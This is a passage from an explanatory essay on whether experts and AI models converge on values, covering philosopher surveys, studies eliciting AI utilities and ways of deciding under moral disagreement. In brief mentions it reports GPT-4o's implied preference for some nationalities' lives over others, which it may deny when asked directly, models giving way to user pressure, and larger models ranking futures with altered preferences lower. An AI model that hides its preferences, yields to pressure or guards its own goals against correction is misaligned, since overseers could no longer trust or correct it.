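Convergence on a value is only one possible explanation for that. American incomes became much less equal over those decades, so an economist whose values never changed might have come to favour more redistribution. The association's membership has also changed, and younger economists may have arrived with different values. To tell whether economists' values converged as they learned more, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly and ask about specific levels of inequality.

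### What philosophers think

Philosophers may be the closest thing to experts on values. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how 1,785 philosophers answered a 2020 survey of 100 questions. About 23% of those invited took part. The table shows the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. The rest were undecided, rejected the question or gave another answer.

| Question | Answers |
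|---|---|
| What makes acts right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| May people eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18% |
| Would you enter the "experience machine"? | No 77%, yes 13% |

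Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do. The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give people the illusion of any pleasant life they chose.

In one survey, philosophers were almost evenly divided among the three main ethical theories, yet about four in five accepted abortion in the first trimester. People can therefore agree on a practical question without agreeing on the theory behind it. The majority on abortion is large for philosophers, since slightly fewer, about 80%, accepted that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

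Philosophers also disagree about many questions unrelated to values. For example, 52% thought the mind is physical and 32% thought it isn't. So their disagreement about ethics may have less to do with values than with how philosophers work or how hard their questions are.

Specialising in a question doesn't seem to bring much more agreement. In the 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism, compared with 62% of all respondents. There is also little sign of rapid convergence over time. The overall share was 56% in the first survey, in 2009. The 2020 survey covered more departments and countries, so some of this small increase may come from asking different people.

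### The order in which philosophers read cases

Philosophers could disagree about values for good reasons, but some of their judgements depend on things that everyone considers irrelevant. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of imaginary cases in different orders. In both cases of one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing a man in front of it. People who have just considered pushing the man tend to judge switching the trolley more harshly.

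The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Many philosophers test such principles against their judgements about cases, so this is a more serious problem than a small change in their opinion of one trolley case.

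In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the effects arose because philosophers answered too quickly or were judging cases outside their specialties. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but the effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

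The second study also used a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme. But when told that 400 people will certainly die under the first programme, most choose the second, although the outcomes are the same. Philosophers were as susceptible to the wording as other academics.

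Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a larger study of five such biases, with results slightly more favorable to experts. Some of the biases affected even specialists in ethics, but the specialists did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich varied whether a moral problem described "you" or somebody else. This changed the answers of both philosophers and non-philosophers, but in opposite directions. Philosophical training may therefore sometimes replace one bias with another.

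Order and wording explain only some of the disagreement among philosophers. That part isn't fundamental, because any reasonable list of errors would include letting the order of two examples decide a moral question. Philosophers who avoided these errors might agree more. But they could be consistent whether they approved of switching the trolley or condemned it, just as Ben could become consistent by changing his mind about either the railway barriers or the speed limit.

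### How people become experts

Experts may hold different views from other people because of what they have learned, or because people with certain views choose to enter the field. In the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers found that more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers. Religious people are more likely to want to spend their careers on the subject, so many of these specialists probably believed in God before they began. The gap is therefore weaker evidence that God exists than it would be if specialists' opinions simply reflected what they had learned.

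The same could be true of moral views. In the United States, about half the public supports the death penalty, while only 18% of the philosophers surveyed considered capital punishment permissible. The arguments may have persuaded the philosophers, but their politics and where they live could also explain the gap. Academic philosophers in English-speaking countries lean heavily to the left, and many philosophers in the survey live in countries that no longer execute anyone.

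*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) compared the views of 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was wrong to regularly eat the meat of mammals such as cows and pigs, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Studying ethics probably explains some of the difference, since students randomly assigned to a class on eating meat became more critical of it. But people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

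The ethicists agreed with each other less than the professors outside philosophy did. Two randomly chosen ethicists would disagree about 48% of the time, compared with 31% for two of the other professors.

Shared training can also produce agreement that has little to do with truth. Suppose that 100 philosophers each have a 60% chance of being right about some yes-or-no question and reach their answers independently. If 80 say yes and 20 say no, the odds that the answer is yes are more than 30 billion to one, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If instead the 80 all copied one teacher and the 20 all copied another, and only the teachers formed their opinions independently, the odds are even, because the two teachers are equally reliable and disagree.

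Real philosophers fall between these extremes. They argue constantly and win attention by criticising each other, but they also read many of the same books and depend on each other for jobs. Economists' agreement raises the same worry, though they can check some of their beliefs against data. Nobody can independently check moral expertise, so we have no basis for using the 60% figure in ethics, or even for assuming that a philosopher is more likely to be right than wrong.

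These experts are also all far from ideal reasoners, so their disagreement is only weak evidence that ideal reasoners would disagree. Their agreement is weak evidence that ideal reasoners would agree, because it may come from a shared culture or a shared mistake.

Extending a trend from ordinary people to experts and then to much more capable minds is also risky. In the skin cream problem, both common shortcuts led to the wrong answer, so a group in which everyone used a shortcut would have agreed completely. People in the top half for numeracy were almost evenly divided, with 48% finding the right answer. In roughly the top tenth, 75% found it. Disagreement can therefore grow before it shrinks as people become more able. If moral questions have answers that are hard to find, ethicists' disagreement about meat could be at the middle stage of such a process. If they don't, more ability might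 never produce agreement. A survey of today's experts would look the same either way.

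## Tests of whether more capable AI models share values

AI models allow a more direct comparison than people do, because researchers can put the same questions to systems that range from barely competent to better than most experts. If greater ability makes values converge, strong models should agree with each other more than weak ones do. Strong models do seem to agree more, but they also have much in common besides their ability.

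### How researchers measure a model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference may always answer "A".

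The researchers then looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility and a standard deviation. For example, if three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose the first over the second 76% of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 92% of the time. The researchers tested the function by predicting choices they had not used to fit it. The function would fit badly if a model preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak, because no set of average utilities is consistent with all three preferences.

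Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled from the largest models formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. High-scoring models also had more similar utilities than low-scoring ones, including when the models came from different companies. The researchers called this "utility convergence".

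Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. The exact rate deserves some caution because it comes from a curve on which each tenfold increase in lives adds the same amount of utility, so a fairly small difference in utility can become a tenfold difference in lives.

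### Why similarity might rise without shared values

Weak models may look less alike partly because their answers are more random. Suppose the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If random error makes up half the variation in each model's measured utilities, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If it makes up 5%, the measured correlation will be 0.76. The models would seem to converge as they improved, even though the correlation between their true utilities had not changed.

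Some of the convergence may also be in beliefs rather than values. A model has to understand what an asteroid impact would do before it can rank the impact below receiving $10. A weak model that gets this wrong has misunderstood the question, so a stronger model's correct ranking does not necessarily mean it has acquired better values.

Later studies have found similar patterns in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, six of them Chinese, and correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. This shows that each model's preferences are fairly consistent, but not that the seven models share the same preferences. The study also reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behavior.

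*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the most capable models cluster around one extreme set of values, while smaller models are scattered across several. If greater capability makes models' values converge, they converge on something other than the human average. The cluster is also fairly loose, because some strong models were about 0.5 units from the human average and others about 1.5, so at least two of them must have been nearly a unit apart.

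### A harder test of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues claimed. They wrote "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, from worst to best, and had models compare each version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often. For example, a model that prefers saving 100 people to receiving a prize should also prefer saving 200 people to receiving the prize.

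On average, models passed 59.5% of these tests, although they put the versions in the right order 97% of the time when comparing them directly. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one. Ajayi and colleagues therefore dispute the claim that coherence grows with scale.

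In the test, a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction. But a model that chooses all seven versions equally often passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%. Its choices hardly changed along the ladders, so that score may overstate how well it weighs one outcome against another.

Models were most coherent about saving lives and species and least coherent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing contradictions in human writing on subjects people disagree about.

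Even perfect coherence would not make two models agree, just as Ann and Ben can each be consistent and still value a life differently.

### How the task changes the answers

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same when they translated or rephrased the questions or added typing errors. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead, telling models that they were writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script and had to choose between two outcomes to complete it. The researchers compared these choices with answers to the bare question, using 50 outcomes and five models from the United States, France and China.

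The broad order of outcomes hardly changed across the five tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings. But about 61% of outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two tasks, and trade-offs changed much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest.

The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89, almost as much as the twofold difference between Ben's 250,000 hours and Ann's 500,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a particular world region. It did so for six of seven regions in school essays, but for none in news articles, in Reddit posts or when asked the question on its own.

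Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 8B, the smallest, was the least. If greater ability gave models fixed values, one would expect the opposite. A more capable model may just be better at predicting what a Reddit post would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects.

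Models are also inconsistent when they estimate someone else's preferences. If a model thinks Ben would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also think he would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such estimates. Ann and Ben should therefore be wary of asking an AI system to work out their exchange rates for them.

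### Why strong models might agree

Mazeika and colleagues think models converge mainly because they learn from overlapping text. Stronger models learn that text more accurately, so they resemble each other more than weaker models do. If so, convergence shows that models are good at learning what people have written, and it would happen whether or not those people were right.

Comparing models from different countries is a weak test of whether they share values. French, Chinese and American companies train their models on much of the same material from the internet, so when the models agree, they have not reached the same view independently. The developer's country is also a poor guide to a model's leanings. Trhlik and colleagues asked models questions such as which of two countries has better "vibes". A French, a Chinese and an American model all leaned towards poorer countries, whereas an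 earlier study had found that GPT-4o-mini, also American, favoured richer ones.

After a model has learned from text, companies train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and this could also make models alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that shared training methods explain why people saw little difference in quality between eight companies' models, though the study did not measure values. Ajayi and colleagues found that the Chinese model GLM-4.5 passed 10% of their ladder tests before this further training and about 80% after it. They had to score the earlier version differently, which may account for some of the gap.

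Equally capable models can behave very differently if companies train them differently. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examined how often sixty models gave way when a user pushed them. Anthropic's models gave way 7% of the time, xAI's 12%, OpenAI's 38%, Google's 44% and Meta's 58%. More capable models gave way less often, but the differences between companies remained after the researchers controlled for release date. The researchers could not tell whether capability itself made models less likely to give way, because newer models were nearly always more capable.

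*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) had the same difficulty. When judging what they read, models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as models from 2024 did. But more of the 2026 models were also large and closed, meaning not released for download. An earlier version of the paper concluded that ability makes models agree with each other but not with human readers. Further measurements showed that agreement with readers was rising too.

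Some models may also have copied their values from other models, because developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a process called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation makes small models' values more coherent, but they have not tested it. Such copying would also make models' values more alike, so their agreement would be no better evidence than agreement among philosophers who all learned their views from one teacher.

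Better reasoning may still lead models to the same values. Reasoning made their choices more coherent, but to show that it also makes their values converge, researchers would need models that learned from very different text and feedback and still came to agree. Sobel asked for similar evidence about people when he said Michael Smith needed examples from radically different cultures.

### Changing a model's values without making it smarter

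Researchers can also change a model's values directly, as Mazeika and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They simulated a citizens' assembly in which a larger model played Americans with backgrounds drawn from census data, and six of these citizens voted on each question. They then trained the small model on about 10,000 of the questions to match its choices to the votes, with a penalty for changes to how it processed ordinary text.

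On questions it had not seen, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This training was not meant to make the model more capable, so its preferences could change a great deal without greater ability. We would expect this if the orthogonality thesis is true, though a small model can't show whether the same would be true of a superintelligence. The training target was one model's estimate of what Americans want. The test questions also had the same format as the training questions, so the new preferences might not persist under changes of task like those Trhlik and colleagues tried.

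The same study gives some reason to think stronger models would be harder to change. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This fits the argument that an agent's goals usually give it a reason to keep those goals, but the researchers found no sign that models were actively resisting such changes.

### Whether skill carries over to judgement

AI systems now match superforecasters on some tests and solve famous problems in mathematics, and in both fields people can eventually check the answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a judgement that is much harder to check, namely which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

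Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time.

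Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from 41% to 60%. If all 19 had been guessing, one would expect the worst to score about 40% and the best about 60%, so even the top score may overstate the models' ability. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so high general ability did not ensure good judgement of this kind.

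Some of the models' errors were basic. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The researchers' own judgements were not very stable either. Before discussion, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. A model that disagrees with the researchers might sometimes be right, but the test would count that as a mistake.

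Models do better when results can show who is right. In *TasteVal* (2026), people and models designed experiments, and the same AI programmer carried them out. The best model beat the expert baseline, which for each task was the best of the attempts by at least two experienced researchers. Anthropic has also had success with AI agents that look for ways to correct faults such as deception in small models, where a benchmark shows whether a correction works.

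Choosing what to study seems harder for AI models. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. This comparison measures how well models predict researchers' choices, which may not have been the best ones.

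A highly skilled model can also show poor judgement in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most other feedback was negative too.

These are all judgements about research or users' wishes, not about what is morally right. Even so, they make it risky to assume that a model that is good at mathematics must also have good moral judgement.

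### What high ratings for moral advice measure

People often rate AI moral advice highly. In a 2024 study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare moral judgements written by GPT-4 with judgements written by people, without telling them that a computer had written any. Participants rated GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

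Participants could rate the advice's correctness, but the researchers had no right answers to check the ratings against. The average rating therefore shows how many people were persuaded. People may rate advice highly because it is clear, polite or close to what they already believe. In the American South before the Civil War, many white readers would probably have given a fluent defence of slavery high ratings.

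Companies also use people's ratings to train AI models, so the models learn to write answers that people rate highly. A high score in a study may show only that this training worked. For example, Ann and Ben might both give top marks to an answer that described the bereaved families and the tired drivers with equal sympathy but never said how many hours a life is worth.

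## Ways of deciding when values still differ

The county has to set a speed limit even if Ann and Ben never agree on how many hours a life is worth. A capable adviser who can't settle that question might still help them reach a decision.

### Three ways to respond

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an AI system that makes decisions for people should act when they disagree about what is right. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, the system should look for the truth, and can treat each friend's opinion as evidence. If one friend wants to go skiing and the other snorkelling, there is no truth to find, so the system should look for a fair compromise. Robinson thinks it isn't obvious which approach to take when people disagree about morality. A third option is to apply a moral theory regardless of what the parties think of it.

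Applying a theory is difficult because people often disagree about which one is true. Designers could instead look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or, following Rawls, principles that people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. But people rarely agree on enough principles to settle a hard case, and they can disagree about what they would accept in Rawls's imaginary situation. Robinson therefore treats the search for shared principles, like discussion, as a first step that may reduce disagreement.

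Compromising and seeking the truth can lead to the same decision. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the lower limit would save nine lives and add 3 million hours of travel time. A compromise might average their figures of 500,000 and 250,000 hours per life, which makes nine lives worth about 3.4 million hours, so the county lowers the limit. A system that sought the truth and thought each figure equally likely to be right would also average them. But if it found that Ben had lowered his figure after buying a haulage firm, it would give his figure less weight, while a compromise that counts everyone equally would still weight both figures the same.

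A system aimed at the truth can also take into account how bad each mistake would be. In Robinson's example, Emma thinks she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. If the system gives each view a 50% chance of being right, it may recommend giving the money away, because neglecting a real duty would be much worse than giving unnecessarily. This approach favours whoever makes the more alarming claim, so people would have a reason to exaggerate.

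Robinson suggests choosing the method with the least "moral risk", which depends on how likely the method is to get morality wrong and how much would be lost if it did. She doesn't think the same method always has the least risk. Seeking the truth relies on evidence about morality, and people disagree about what counts as good evidence, so it may be less safe than it seems. People may also disagree about which method to use, and a system that uses one of the methods to settle that dispute has already chosen that method. Estimating moral risk has a similar problem, because someone must first judge how bad each mistake would be.

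### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

One well-known proposal uses different methods for facts and values. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Hanson suggested a system he named "futarchy", in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and betting markets would then choose the policies. Traders would bet on how high the measure would be if a proposed policy became law and how high it would be otherwise. The market would cancel bets on whichever option the government didn't take. If the prices clearly implied that the policy would raise expected welfare, it would become law.

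In the speed-limit dispute, the representatives might value a life at 375,000 hours, so a lower limit would have to save at least eight lives to be worth 3 million hours. The county would lower the limit if the market's forecast was 8.4 lives saved and keep the old one if it was 3.6. The traders would make money by forecasting correctly, so they wouldn't need to care about road deaths.

Hanson has fairly good evidence for the betting half of the system. For example, he cites a comparison in which betting markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections 451 times out of 596. There is much less evidence about the whole system. Hanson's short summary, *Futarchy*, calls it "as yet untried", though people who run blockchain organisations have since taken up the idea.

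Futarchy should work best where people share goals and disagree about how to reach them. Hanson gives the example of a central bank, where most people want high growth, low inflation and low unemployment, and argue mainly about interest rates. People who disagree about goals will also disagree about which measure of welfare to use. Hanson suggests that the measure could include lifespan, leisure, the environment, and even the welfare of foreigners and animals. It could also divide people into groups and add up the square roots of their incomes, so that an extra dollar counts for more in a poorer group. A market can't determine how much more it should count, so someone would still have to decide that.

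Representatives could also write a policy into the measure. If they wanted a certain road, they could define national welfare to include a large bonus for building it, and traders would have to agree that building it would raise welfare as defined. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms, and says that at worst the system would become something like ordinary democracy. But people value some actions for their own sake, and he would allow the measure to count rights violations as bad in themselves. If the representatives gave a large negative value to cutting down a particular wood, a court would have to decide whether they were expressing a value or trying to block a road through it.

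The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. One difficulty is that people often vote for things as means to something else. A voter may want national income in the measure because she thinks that richer people are happier. If she is wrong, the market will still favour policies that raise income, even if they don't make people happier. Representatives could include happiness itself, but it is harder to measure. Hanson thinks rough measures are good enough, and suggests that independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres. Random errors in such rankings may do little harm, but he accepts that markets would also favour policies that raised the measure without raising welfare.

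Hanson proposes a partial remedy for a badly designed measure of welfare. A second market would predict how each policy would affect welfare as representatives will define it a year later, and could veto the policy. Traders in this market would bet partly on whether representatives will correct their mistakes and partly on how their values will change, for better or worse.

The prices are also conditional forecasts, so they can mislead if the decision reveals something that traders don't know. Hanson proposes letting the market prices determine the decision at a fixed time, or letting the best-informed people trade.

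### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A system that combines beliefs and values separately can reject a plan that everyone wants. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), Mongin imagines an international organisation offering to build a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and its fast-growing neighbour. Everyone wants the bridge. Some people in the poor country want it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without changing much.

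Suppose having no bridge is worth 0. Ann thinks a bridge would have a 90% chance of transforming the country. She values it at +1 if it does and −5 if it doesn't, because a little convenience would help the old ways survive. Ben thinks the chance is 10%, and he values the bridge at −5 if it transforms the country and +1 if it doesn't. The bridge's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4 for Ann and 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4 for Ben.

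Now suppose an official averages their probabilities and their values separately. The average probability is 50%. The average value of the bridge is −2 whether or not the country changes, so the official expects −2 and turns down a bridge that both of them want.

The table shows what each would expect if they shared a probability.

| Shared chance of transformation | Ann expects | Ben expects | Average |
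|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.4 | +0.4 | −2 |
| 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 90% | +0.4 | −4.4 | −2 |

Ann wants the bridge only if the chance is above five in six, and Ben wants it only if the chance is below one in six. They both want it only because they disagree about the chance. If they both accepted the same forecaster's estimate, at least one of them would stop wanting the bridge.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed that this problem is hard to avoid. They considered groups whose beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and whose values depend only on the members' values. They required that the group adopt any probability that all members agree on, and that it never choose an option when there is another that every member prefers. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only if one member's beliefs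 always become the group's.

Adopting one person's beliefs wouldn't save the bridge if the official still averaged the values. At Ann's probability of 90%, the average is still −2, so the official would also have to give Ann's values about 92% of the weight. Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. If a group has consistent probabilities and utilities of its own and follows its members' unanimous preferences, then under some technical conditions it must copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. With a slightly stronger requirement to follow the members' preferences, no rule can meet all the requirements.

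### Whether such agreement deserves respect

These theorems are a problem only if a group should always do what all its members want. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that it shouldn't always do so. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Even at 85%, each expects a value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

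The duellists' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is badly overconfident. If they had similar beliefs, they wouldn't fight. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the duellists' agreement gives society no good reason to favour the duel, but they don't claim that society should stop it.

They propose requiring a group to follow its members' shared preferences only when the members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group can then use one weighted average of everyone's probabilities and another of everyone's utilities. The official who turned down the bridge used a rule of this kind.

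Averaging probabilities has its own fault, because the result can depend on whether people average before or after they see new evidence. When Ann and Ben had different priors, evidence that was four times as likely if a claim was true moved her from 50% to 80% and him from 20% to 50%. Their new figures average 65%, but averaging first would have taken them from 35% to about 68%. A geometric average of the odds avoids this. Their starting odds of 1:1 and 1:4 average to 1:2, which the evidence raises to 2:1, or 67%. Averaging after the evidence gives the same result. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group can be fully rational in this sense only if it combines values by ordinary averaging and beliefs by geometric averaging, given some modest conditions that include a weaker requirement to respect unanimity.

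People may still have a right to do what they all agree to do. Mongin distinguishes the democratic principle that citizens' decisions are legitimate from the claim that a shared preference shows which option is better. On this view, the people in his example may be entitled to vote for the bridge, but the organisation can't use their agreement as its reason to pay for it. An adviser who knows what effects the bridge would have should tell them before they vote.

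Mongin also shows that shared beliefs can mislead. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that they know contains very few white balls, and each sees only his own ball. Both tell an observer that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A person would say this only if he had drawn a white ball and assumed that the other had not. The observer can infer that both balls are white, so the number is even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would change their minds too, as in the exchanges that lead to agreement in Aumann's theorem.

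### Trading across moral views

People who agree on the facts can sometimes use their different values to make a deal. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they consider a larger good, and neither has to persuade the other.

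Ann and Ben could make a similar deal. Suppose the county is also considering whether to reopen a level crossing, which would save drivers 2 million hours a year but lead to five more deaths. The speed limit would add 3 million hours to drivers' journeys and save ten lives. The table shows the value each of them places on each proposal, in millions of hours.

| | Speed limit | Level crossing | Both |
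|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (500,000 hours a life) | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Ben (250,000 hours a life) | −0.5 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

Ann and Ben each oppose one of the proposals, but both would vote for the package. Together, the proposals save five lives for 1 million hours, or 200,000 hours per life, which both consider worthwhile. Unlike the people who wanted the bridge, Ann and Ben agree about what will happen, so their deal doesn't depend on either of them being wrong.

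Moral trade can work even when people want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Both would rather give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam than let their donations cancel out. Disagreement about facts can prevent such a trade. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well, each sees the two donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side. They will then agree only if both think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side. A shared forecast of how well the charities use money could make such trades easier.

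Both people must think a trade is better than what would happen without it. They also need two kinds of trust. Victoria must believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can't easily check. She must also believe that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, and Paul himself may not be sure of that. Contracts and deposits help assure her that he has stopped, but they don't help much in showing whether he would have stopped without the trade.

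Politicians often trade votes, but Ord finds few organised markets for moral trade. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped American voters in different states swap votes. A site called Repledge planned to let Republicans and Democrats cancel out their 2012 donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before any swaps took place, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to remove many of these obstacles. It could search for deals that people would never notice and make contracts that nobody could break. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. But groups with similar values may have less to gain from trade. Two people who think worship matters most but believe in different gods may find it harder to strike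 a deal with each other than with an environmentalist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry more about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, so carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth.

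The technology that makes promises reliable could also make threats more believable. Bargaining starts from what would happen without a deal, so people can gain by making that outcome worse or pretending they will. Ord's second kind of trust is partly about this problem. For example, if Victoria pays people to stop eating meat, some may claim to eat more than they do.

### AI that drafts statements for a group

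AI can also help a group look for a statement that all its members will accept. Tessler and colleagues built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a social or political question. A language model, trained to write statements that groups would rate highly, drafted a statement for the whole group, then revised it after the members criticised it.

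Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. This result concerns the quality of the drafting, since people can prefer one statement to another without changing their minds about the question.

The researchers therefore also asked people for their own positions before and after the process. They measured agreement as the difference in size between the two sides, as a share of the group, so a group of five that split three to two scored 20%. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average after the AI mediation, equivalent to four people changing sides in an evenly split group of 100. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not become less divided.

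So positions moved a little. As with the America in One Room weekend, the results don't show whether people changed their values or learned facts from the other members.

Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the exercise in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models help people deliberate. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. People who never speak to each other may agree on a text without coming to trust one another.

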